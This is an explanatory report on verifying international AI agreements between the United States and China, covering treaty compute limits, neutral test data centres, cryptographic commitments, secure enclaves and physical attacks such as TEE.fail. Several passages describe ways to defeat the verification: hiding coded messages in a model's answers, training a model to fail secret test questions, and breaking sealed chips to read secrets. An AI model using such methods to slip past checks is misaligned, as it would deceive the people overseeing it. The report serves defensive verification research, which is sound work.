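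A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI could cause human extinction, gives more definite answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, but each power would continue to make its own checks. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but while it has only two members, either could probably block the other.

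Their limits concern the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. The draft would therefore stop development of the kind of models that rivals most want to test. The body would spend much of its time finding chips and checking their use, and would have less need to measure how dangerous each new model was.

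Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the inspections might leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also propose that intelligence agencies help find the chips. After Iraq, both powers would have reason to ask what else those agencies might be looking for. The draft at least discloses their role, and a rival can prepare more easily for an intelligence service it knows is taking part than for one posing as a neutral inspector.

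### Direct and indirect verification

How much an international body learns also depends on whether it inspects the model itself or relies on someone else's inspection. Harack and colleagues use "direct verification" for inspections by a rival state or by an international organisation whose inspectors have direct access to the relevant people, equipment and activities. In indirect verification, the verifier relies on another institution, usually a national regulator.

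In indirect verification, an international organisation can judge whether each state has put agreed standards into its own law, much as international bodies do in civil aviation, shipping and finance. The national regulator then deals with the companies. A third state can make the assessment instead, or states can send groups of experts to examine one another's compliance, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do when they review each other's defences against money laundering.

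The inspecting side tends to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the inspected side tends to prefer indirect verification, which lets it keep its most valuable secrets at home. In an indirect arrangement, an American agency might test American models and a Chinese agency might test Chinese ones, while an international body checked only that both used the agreed methods. No weights would cross a border, and each country's evaluators would already be subject to its secrecy laws.

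The main objection is that each rival would have to believe the other's government. That may be acceptable for a commercial model if the regulator is independent of the company and has something to lose from a false report. For a military model, the regulator and the model's owner would both belong to the same state. The international body could look for signs of cheating, such as missing records or scores that differ sharply from those of similar models. But if it could never run a test itself, a careful government could probably deceive it.

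Neither the United States nor China has an obvious agency to test AI models. American reviews of new models are voluntary, as Bessent has said, and CnAISDA did not appear equipped for testing in 2025. Both governments would need to give some institution the right to examine models before an international organisation had anything to certify.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international organisation is desirable, but they think one is most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. They add that its members must be able to see enough of its work to trust it, but not so much that the risk of leaks makes it unsuitable for sensitive tasks. A small joint office might therefore be enough for an agreement between only the United States and China. A larger organisation would become more useful if other countries began to build models of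 similar strength, or if the two powers wanted others to obey the same limits.

### What Washington and Beijing would allow

Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met Xi a few hours later. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk", so not all of Washington's allies share the American position.

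Xi has argued for wider cooperation, saying in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. He also described the dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

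Trump's statement rules out an international regulator that could delay or forbid the release of an American model. It doesn't clearly rule out a technical service that runs agreed tests and reports to the two governments, as long as the service has no power over what they do next. American officials might still see such a service as the first step towards a regulator. They would be more likely to accept it if it were part of a bilateral agreement, had few members and could not expand its own mandate.

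China's position appears to leave more room for a UN inspectorate, which would be compatible with a central UN role. But although China has called for global governance, neither Guo's remarks nor WAICO's stated aims include an offer to let foreigners test Chinese models. China may want the UN to set principles and help poorer countries, but not to inspect models. The United States could learn more about Beijing's intentions by proposing reciprocal tests of one commercial model from each country than by debating the UN's role in general.

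Even if both governments accepted a UN inspectorate, it could not have the powers that UNSCOM had in Iraq. The Security Council imposed those inspections on a country that had just lost a war. The United States and China are permanent members of the council, so either could veto a resolution to force inspectors on it or punish it for a bad result. An international tester of their models would therefore need the consent of both governments, and either could withdraw it when a test began to go against them.

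## A neutral data centre that both sides have inspected

An international inspectorate protects secrets largely through rules about what its staff may see and say. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would rely much less on staff. Each rival would put its secrets into a computer system that both had inspected, and the system would output only an answer that they had agreed to release.

The scheme needs two data centres. The model's owner runs one in its own country, where it trains and operates its models. A neutral state or institution runs the other, which holds a model only while it is being tested there. Harack and colleagues call their goal "verifiable confidential computing", meaning that nobody else can tell what the owner computed but the owner can later prove exactly what it did. They know of no system that achieves this, though they think existing hardware could come close.

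### Inspecting the buildings

Both rivals must first be sure that each data centre contains the declared machines and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing two practices from nuclear inspectors: comparing the finished building with its design, to rule out hidden rooms, and installing tamper-evident cameras. After intensive initial inspections, the inspectors would return when the owner wanted to change equipment, when the rival demanded a visit, or at random times.

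Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could show that somebody had opened a machine without showing what its chips were computing. But sensors can leak secrets. Someone who reads a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it, whereas the site's total power use is much safer to share.

Repairs are another opening for a cheat, and AI chips often break. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take failure rates from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model and estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate:

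- A large owner's site with 200,000 chips would have 200,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 96 failures a day.
- A neutral site with 16 chips, enough for one copy of a trillion-weight model, would have a failure every 50,000 ÷ 16 = 3,125 hours, or about every 130 days.

An inspector could easily watch every repair at the small site, but watching every repair at the large one would require a permanent team and slow the owner's work.

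Inspectors can learn least about the chips. Imaging an advanced chip layer by layer destroys it, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. Taking apart a sample of chips may catch a cheat who has to alter many of them, but not one who needs to alter only one. Both rivals would therefore depend on the manufacturer. Simpler equipment, such as a device that monitors network traffic, can use older kinds of chip that both sides can examine or build together.

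### Fingerprints of secret data

The neutral site tests a copy, so the rival needs proof that the owner uses the same model. Cryptographic commitments provide much of this proof. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It is easy to compute, but it is infeasible to recover the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string. A one-terabyte model can have a 64-character commitment, and changing a single weight would produce a completely different one.

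A common form is:

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here *m* is the data, *r* is a random number that the owner keeps secret, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is a public function that turns the result into the short string *C*. The random number matters when the data is easy to guess. If the owner committed to the word "yes" without it, the rival could compute *H*("yes") and *H*("no") and see which one matched *C*. To open the commitment, the owner reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone who has them can recompute *C*. In this scheme, the owner reveals them only to the machines at the neutral site.

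A commitment proves that two pieces of data are the same, but an owner could still commit to a harmless model while running a dangerous one. The fingerprints therefore have to come from equipment that the rival has inspected and that sits where the real data passes. Harack and colleagues suggest using AI chips with a sealed area, or devices on the network cables that fingerprint all traffic while the owner stores the full record. The chips are already on sale, but engineers still have to develop the network devices. At a site with both, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems.

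The rival can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If the owner has falsified a fraction *f* of the records and the rival opens *k*, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent probability, however many records exist. But if only one record out of a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. The neutral site should therefore always check the fingerprint of the model itself.

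If the rival also wants to know how the owner trained the model, the neutral site could repeat part of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method but warns that the information involved might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. These checks can't reveal what the owner runs in secret data centres, so the rival would still need other ways to look for them.

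### Controlling what enters and leaves

Each site also needs what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. They describe four versions:

| Version | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The site has no outside connection. Couriers bring encrypted files, and the keys travel separately. | Inspectors cannot monitor the site from a distance unless some signal leaves it. |
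| Monitored network | Inspected devices fingerprint all traffic. | A cheat may hide data inside permitted messages. |
| Enforced encryption | The gateway locks all outgoing data with keys from both sides. | An intruder inside the machines can read the data before the gateway locks it. |
| Monitored network with enforced encryption | The devices record all traffic, and any copy that escapes is unreadable. | Both sides have more equipment to inspect. |

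Hidden messages are hard to stop because a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same question, so the choice of answer can carry a code. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that removes hidden signals from the timing and addressing of messages, without any processor that both sides must trust. They have not tested it in hardware, and it cannot remove a code from the answers themselves. Even if the rival checked answers by running the model again, they estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token. For a very large site, the worst case is:

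- Leak: 200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second
- Time to leak a one-terabyte model: 8 trillion bits ÷ 40 million = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

This assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and that the cheat controls every answer. At a neutral site with 16 chips, the same method would take about 79 years, and the site would not need to send the model's answers out. The leak is therefore mainly a problem at the owner's site, where the rival fears that the owner will smuggle out the products of undeclared work.

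### Locking a model with two keys

Double encryption would stop the owner from using a new model before the test. When training ends, the machines at the owner's site lock the model with one key from the owner and another from the rival, so that neither can open it alone. The model then goes to the neutral site, where the machines unlock it for testing. If it passes, the rival, which never sees the model, gives its key to the owner, which can then unlock the copy at its own site.

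The rival could also withhold its key if the test gave inconsistent results. Harack and colleagues consider this useful, because an owner who has spent heavily on training will want to resolve the problem quickly. If the agreement broke down, the owner would presumably have to train the model again. However, a rival that had fallen behind could dispute a result just to delay the owner. The two sides could reduce this risk by leaving a spare copy of the rival's key with a judge they both accept, though the judge could then release a model that had not passed.

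Double encryption works only if no unencrypted copy of the model exists elsewhere. To be sure of that, the rival would have to monitor the owner's site from the start of training, so the method does not help with a model that the owner already uses.

### A biology test with secret questions

Suppose a rival fears that a new model could help a non-expert make a virus more contagious. Its biologists write 200 questions with short answers. Their government keeps the questions secret because they hint at which methods work. The two sides agree that the model fails the test if it answers more than 120 questions correctly. If everything works as designed, each party sees the following:

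| Step | Owner | Rival | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sides agree on the subject, the threshold and the number of tests | The terms | The terms | The terms, if the sides share them |
| 2. Inspected equipment fingerprints the model at the owner's site | The model and its fingerprint | The model's fingerprint | Nothing |
| 3. The rival fingerprints its questions and answers | The fingerprint of the questions and answers | The questions, the answers and their fingerprint | Nothing |
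| 4. Both sides read the program that will ask the questions and mark the answers | The program | The program | The program, if the sides share it |
| 5. The model and the questions arrive at the neutral site, both encrypted | The size of the rival's delivery | The size of the owner's delivery | The size of both deliveries |
| 6. The machines unlock the files, check the fingerprints and run the test | That a test is running | That a test is running | That a test is running, and how much power the site uses |
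| 7. The site releases the verdict | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, if the sides agree |
| 8. The machines delete the files | Proof of deletion | Proof of deletion | Proof of deletion |

Unlike a host that runs the model on ordinary machines, this host sees almost nothing as long as the hardware works as intended. The remaining risk lies mostly in the hardware and its supplier, because a hidden flaw in the chips could reveal both the model and the questions.

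The two sides have to limit the number of tests because each verdict, even a simple pass or fail, reveals more about the model. The model's score is a whole number from 0 to 200. If the rival could repeat the test with a new threshold each time, it could halve the range of possible scores with every verdict and find the exact score in eight tests. Changing the questions would be even more intrusive, because a test with a single question would show whether the model knew a particular fact.

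### Who watches the watchers?

The owner can read the marking program but not the questions, so it cannot be sure what the test is for. The rival might include questions about the owner's military vaccines and arrange the other questions so that the verdict depends on the vaccine answers. If the owner reads the questions to prevent this, its engineers can train the model to get those questions wrong. The neutral site could run a second program to check the questions, but somebody would then have to check that program, and so on.

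Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and do not claim to have solved it. They offer five possible remedies:

- People from neutral states read the secret questions. They could recognise a question about vaccines, but they would also learn what the rival was worried about.
- Experts publish programs that check secret tests. The rival could study these programs and design a test that got past them, though this would take extra work.
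- Several governments privately develop their own tests and checking programs, then compare results. A disagreement would show that something was wrong but not whose test was at fault.
- The rival declares the purpose and structure of its test, and the site replaces some of the secret questions with public ones on the same subject. If the results change sharply, the secret questions may have had another purpose. But they may also just have been harder, so the declaration would have to be very precise.
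- The rival commits to its questions before it knows how the site will check them. It then risks either getting caught or having to refuse an obviously harmless check. Each check works properly only once, because the rival can prepare for it next time.

The neutral readers are the most likely to recognise an improper question, but they would bring back the human intermediary that the data centre was supposed to replace. The other remedies make cheating riskier without ruling it out. That may be good enough for a commercial model, because the rival could learn a good deal about it through an ordinary account anyway. The owner of a military model would have good reason to refuse secret questions because of the camouflage problem.

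The same difficulty arises when the rival wants to examine the code that trained the model. If its checking program looks for a particular technique, the rival learns from the result whether the owner uses it. The owner can read the program and refuse the check, but an owner who is cheating can also use what they read to write training code that passes. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over which checks are acceptable, and cannot say where this would end.

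### Whether people may look inside

An expert might still have to judge some answers, and people could step in when the automatic tests gave a worrying or unclear result. Harack and colleagues think human judgement would add most with small items, such as the owner's plan for using a model. A person examining trillions of weights could learn little that software had not already found.

Under the proposal, the experts work inside the neutral site and see only material that the owner has agreed to show them. For each judgement, they can send out a single bit, yes or no. They could do this with something as simple as a flag that both governments can see from outside the building.

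The experts could still take sensitive information home in their memories, though not the model weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American research institute IAPS, points out that files of about a terabyte are impossible to memorise or pass on in conversation. But an expert could remember one of the rival's questions, or a dangerous technique from the model's answer.

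Companies already accept some of this risk. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. For a test between rivals, Harack and colleagues suggest banning the experts from working for any government or major AI company for several years. They also consider making the experts live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. An expert could at least see the most sensitive material at the start of a long appointment and do less sensitive work there afterwards.

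### The nuclear information barrier

Arms control engineers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A government dismantling a warhead may want to prove that the warhead is real, but the inspectors' measurements could reveal how to build one. To guard against this, a device called an information barrier sits between the measuring instrument and the inspectors. According to a UK government description of its arms control research, the device processes the instrument's data so that the inspectors don't need to see it, and gives them only a pass or fail.

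Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, designed such a device together in the UK-Norway Initiative. In the exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed host with a mock dismantlement site, and Britain played the inspectors. The British team visited the site in December 2008 and negotiated what it would be allowed to see. The full inspection followed in June 2009, when the teams tried two prototypes in the first field test of the technology, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium, so no real weapon secrets were at risk.

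Joint design mattered because neither side could trust a device that the other had built alone. A host could build one that always showed a pass, and an inspector could build one that secretly recorded the measurements. Norway's specialists learned how to design and use a barrier, and how an inspection looks to the country with something to hide, without needing to learn how a warhead works. According to a presentation published by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016), the project made progress while carefully avoiding any transfer of information that could help spread nuclear weapons. The project showed that a state without a secret technology can help build the equipment for inspecting it, which is encouraging for a neutral country without a frontier model of its own.

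The exercise left two important problems open. FFI (2010), from Norway's defence research institute, discusses the initialisation problem, which is how inspectors can know that the first object the host shows them is a real warhead. A barrier can confirm that an object has certain properties, but a well-made fake might have them too. The second problem is how inspectors can trust the barrier after it has been out of their sight. A common idea is to build many copies of the barrier and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart, while the host uses the rest.

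*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two governments, reports that work continued after 2010 on information barriers and on confidence in the wider process. IPNDV, a larger group of countries with and without nuclear weapons, later ran its own exercise. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that information barriers and other tools offer a way forward, though tough challenges remain.

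The initialisation problem is easier to handle for AI models than for warheads, because copies of a model are identical down to the last bit, while two warheads of the same type may differ slightly. If inspected equipment has fingerprinted the model that the owner's customers use, the neutral site can check that it has received the same one. But the testing equipment is harder to inspect. Inspectors can take apart a simple radiation detector and compare it with its design, but they could not use an advanced AI chip after doing the same to it.

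### Time, outside tools and missing hardware

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify detailed rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They think some parts might be ready much earlier, and that a focused team might build and install the network devices in as little as several months. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

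The pilots so far are small. In mid-2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* described a system the company was building on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips to monitor network traffic and repeat a model's computations. It also described a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies develop such technology. No rival government has inspected the rack, so even if the system works, the political side of the arrangement will remain untested.

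The scheme also does not cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, so it could not test whether a model can run a fraud on real websites. Every website the model visited could send data in or carry data out, and the rival would have no inspected record of what happened at the website's end. The biology test avoids this problem because all the questions are inside the building. For the fraud test, evaluators could build imitation websites at the neutral site, but the rival would then have to accept that the model might behave differently on the real internet.

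### Security against a capable state

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025, citing RAND's 2024 study of the theft of model weights, that no civilian AI data centre was thought secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They added that reaching that level of security would take years of intense effort. The IFP, an American policy institute, also warned that protecting American AI systems from hostile states was still years away.

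The outlook has since improved, at least in theory. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest on RAND's five-level scale, is meant to resist the most capable states. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that engineers could build SL5 sites for running trained models with proven technology. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them through devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components do what the design requires.

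Such a site would have few outside connections, fixed software and very limited physical access. These restrictions would frustrate a company with millions of customers, but most would be manageable at a site that ran one agreed test at a time. Fixed software would cause the most difficulty, since evaluators might want to try new tools after seeing a model's first answers. RAND recommended starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its conclusion is about what engineers could build rather than a site that has already withstood an attack.

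Standards are also beginning to appear. When IAPS assessed AI data centres, it found no security standard written specifically for them. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for the highest security level. In July NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held a workshop with sessions on that work, on a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and on a government framework for AI data centres. NIST has also drafted its own guidance, which lists insiders and firmware tampering among the threats, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

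The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. This gap matters particularly on foreign soil, because a host government could place receivers in the next building without entering the test site. The rivals would need to shield the machines and control some of the land around them.

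An American or Chinese company building an SL5 site for itself can keep foreigners out and put one security team in charge, but a neutral test site has to admit inspectors from the country whose spies the owner fears most, and two governments decide who may enter. Harack and colleagues accept that mutual inspection makes security harder, but they expect the extra scrutiny to expose weaknesses that a single owner would miss. The two governments could check this cheaply by paying teams from both countries to try to steal a public model from a testbed like the one proposed for Singapore.

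## Sealed hardware and cryptographic proof

A neutral data centre needs machines that hide their contents from its operators. Chip makers already sell processors with a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which is a sealed area of the chip meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. Rivals could use an enclave in a test instead of relying on a trusted person.

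### How a chip proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operator of an ordinary rented computer could cheat, either by reading the customer's data or by running a different program and sending back false results.

The chip prevents the first by encrypting everything the enclave holds in memory. It creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip prevents the second through remote attestation. The maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the machine loads its software, it computes a fingerprint of each layer, from the firmware up to the test program, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints.

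A signed fingerprint can identify the running software only to someone who knows what the fingerprint should be. Both sides therefore need the source code and a way to compile it into a bit-for-bit identical program, so that each can compute the expected fingerprint. They also have to read the code, because the seal gives no protection if the program allows remote logins or sends copies of its inputs elsewhere.

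Outsiders cannot do this for the chip's lowest layers, because the maker keeps that code secret. Trask and colleagues consider the risk limited because every customer gets the same code, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. But a supplier who knew that a shipment was going to a test site for rival states could alter the chips themselves. The site could make this harder by buying machines at random from ordinary stock.

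### A sealed test, step by step

A test of this kind would run as follows:

1. The owner and the rival agree on the test and on who will receive the result. One of them, or the host, starts the enclave. Whoever starts it can also switch it off, but gains no other privilege.
2. Each side sends the enclave a random number and asks for an attestation. The chip includes the number in its signed reply, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
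3. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificates and the fingerprints against its own. The reply also contains a temporary public key. Only the enclave can open what the two sides encrypt with it.
4. The owner sends the encrypted weights and inference code. The rival sends its encrypted questions and marking code.
5. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs the test.
6. The enclave releases a signed score.
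7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which the signed statement ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the marking code and the questions. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log, so neither side can later attach the score to a different model or test.

Approving the code in step 5 is difficult when the code is secret. An owner may not want to reveal its inference code, and an evaluator may want to hide how it marks answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list might include adding two tables of numbers but nothing that can send data outside the enclave. The rival would then know that the hidden code could not leak its questions, but not whether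 the code let the model perform as well as it can.

### Who could still cheat

The enclave removes the need to trust an administrator who can log into the machine. The two sides remain exposed to several others:

| Party | What it could do | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build in a weakness, or certify a false chip | Damage to its business if customers found out |
| Anyone who steals a signing key | Make an ordinary computer look sealed | The maker can revoke the key once it learns of the theft |
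| Company that checks attestations | Approve a false one | Each side can do its own checking |
| Authors of the enclave's software | Leave a flaw, by accident or on purpose | Both sides can read the code |
| Host | Stop the test, or tamper with the machine by hand | Guards and cameras that both sides control |

According to Trask and colleagues, an operator would have to collude with the chip maker to break the seal, so customers can trust the seal if they think collusion is unlikely. A company renting a computer may reasonably think so, but a state has more reason to worry, because one government may be able to give orders to both the operator and the chip maker. If an American cloud company runs the test on American chips, a Chinese model owner would be wise to treat the two companies as a single party.

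### What Nvidia's chips now support

The MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that secure evaluation was nearly solved in theory for basic tests. It was much less certain about the hardware, because existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and a weakness that couldn't be repaired in those chips could take several years to fix. Tests in which the evaluator retrains the model or studies its internal workings would be harder to arrange, because both sides would have to specify in advance what the evaluator may run and see.

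The report gave three reasons to doubt Confidential Computing, Nvidia's sealed mode. On the H100 it worked only with a single chip, Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, and it had not been tested enough in real use.

Sealed modes are no longer limited to a single chip. Nvidia now offers one that protects eight H100 or H200 chips together, although it leaves the fast links between them unencrypted to improve performance. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed the newer B200 for single-chip use only. The B200 and B300 now support sealed groups of up to eight chips with encrypted links, and Nvidia claims models run at up to 98 percent of their normal speed. The cloud company Super Protocol (2026) also lists a sealed mode for a Vera Rubin system of 72 chips.

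With these changes, a single sealed server could hold the trillion-weight model in the Singapore example. The model would not fit on eight H100 chips, but eight B200 chips have about 180 gigabytes of memory each, or roughly 1,440 gigabytes in total. However, later research has strengthened the report's concerns about physical attacks.

### Trials

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

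Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest proposing, reading and approving code. Two hostile governments would need far longer, since each would have to search the other's code for traps.

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, measured the cost of sealing in 2025. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, in Amazon's enclaves and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Those enclaves could not use graphics chips, which run AI models much faster than ordinary processors, so the team compared four set-ups:

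| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, sealed, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, unsealed, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, unsealed, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, unsealed | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

On four cores, sealing multiplied the cost by about 2.2, and running without a graphics chip multiplied it by about 22. Compressing the model also lowered its scores compared with those on the graphics chip, which ran it at higher precision. Both penalties should shrink on sealed graphics chips. The trial still showed that the whole procedure, including the signed score, works.

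The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, inside an enclave. AVERI, an American evaluation institute, used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

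This went further than Singapore's earlier tests of public models. But the institute acted as an evaluator, and Google owned both the model and the sealed H100, which was in its cloud. Google's services also signed and checked the attestations, and Trask, Messing and colleagues admit that this increased the trust placed in the company. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's software exactly, because doing so required private signing keys. Some of Google's inference code also stayed hidden and did not meet the approved-list rule, because rewriting it would have taken too much work.

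AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a cooperative trial with a company that had little to gain from stealing the prompts. A Chinese evaluator testing an American military model could not accept it, because it would have to rely on the model's owner to vouch for the machine meant to prevent the owner from cheating. The report on the trial gives no scores, so it is also hard to tell whether the enclave affected the results.

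None of the organisations that ran these trials is Chinese. NIST, the American standards institute, is gaining experience through an agreement to work with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software. A trial between China and the United States could begin as the 2024 pilot did, with a public model and harmless questions, so that engineers could practise agreeing on the code.

### The host as attacker

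Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the chip encrypts a sealed machine's memory, so even an operator who physically inspected it could not recover the data. Researchers had already cast doubt on this claim in October 2025, when they revealed an attack called TEE.fail, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack works against Intel's and AMD's sealed processors, which Nvidia's sealed mode relies on.

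Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys, including one that Intel processors use for attestation. The processor was fully up to date and still counted as trustworthy. With the stolen key, the researchers could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running programs without any protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work.

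WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). They worked only on an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail affects the latest servers.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. Intel also indicated that it could not fix the problem in existing processors with a software update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

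The makers' position makes sense for their main customers. A bank that rents computers from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers breaking in over the internet and employees misusing their passwords. It expects the cloud company to guard the building, because the company would lose its business if customers found engineers taking servers apart. Sealed server chips therefore rely on the operator for physical security.

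At a neutral test site, the host is the operator. It keeps the machines in its own building for months, and its intelligence service can afford much better equipment than the researchers had. The makers have therefore excluded the attacker a model owner would fear most. A successful attack could also be hard to notice, because both sides would receive valid signatures and send in their secrets while the host read everything on an unsealed machine.

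Schnabl and colleagues had also said their design would resist physical attackers. The 2025 attacks did not target the Amazon system used in that design, but they show that encrypted memory alone is not enough to stop such attackers. They also undermine the claim that an operator needs the chip maker's help. The Gemini trial used the same family of Intel technology that TEE.fail defeated.

Some users of sealed chips have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure location, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Without a list of approved processors, a thief who has extracted a key from one processor could use it to vouch for a machine somewhere else. But if the host alone decides which locations are secure, both rivals have to trust the host again.

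The site's cameras and inspections would therefore have to protect the sealed chips. If both rivals watched the machines from delivery to disposal, the host would have little chance to attach anything to them. The chips would in turn protect the secrets from administrators and from hackers who got in over the network. Either safeguard would be much weaker alone, because cameras cannot monitor software and a sealed chip cannot reliably detect careful physical tampering.

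Future hardware might better resist such an engineer. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor that monitors each AI chip inside a protective enclosure and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Manufacturers have used similar enclosures around smaller security chips for more than 20 years. Disabling the chip during a model test would be a minor loss, since the owner would still have the original weights and the rival would still have its questions.

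### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptography can be used to run or check a test without relying on a sealed chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, the owner could prove that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain set of answers. The rival could check the proof on its own computer without learning anything else about the weights.

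A zero-knowledge proof protects the model but not a secret test, because the owner sees the questions when it runs the model to produce the proof. Multiparty computation, the method behind Szabo's example of a buyer and a seller, can protect both. The participants split their data into pieces that look random and calculate with the pieces, so nobody sees the whole model or all the questions. Some versions assume that everybody follows the procedure. Rivals cannot assume that, so they would need a version that detects cheating, which takes more computation.

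| Method | Hides the model from the rival | Hides the questions from the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chip | Yes | Yes | Depends on the chip maker and on physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Producing the proof takes a great deal of computing |
| Multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | The participants have to exchange huge amounts of data |

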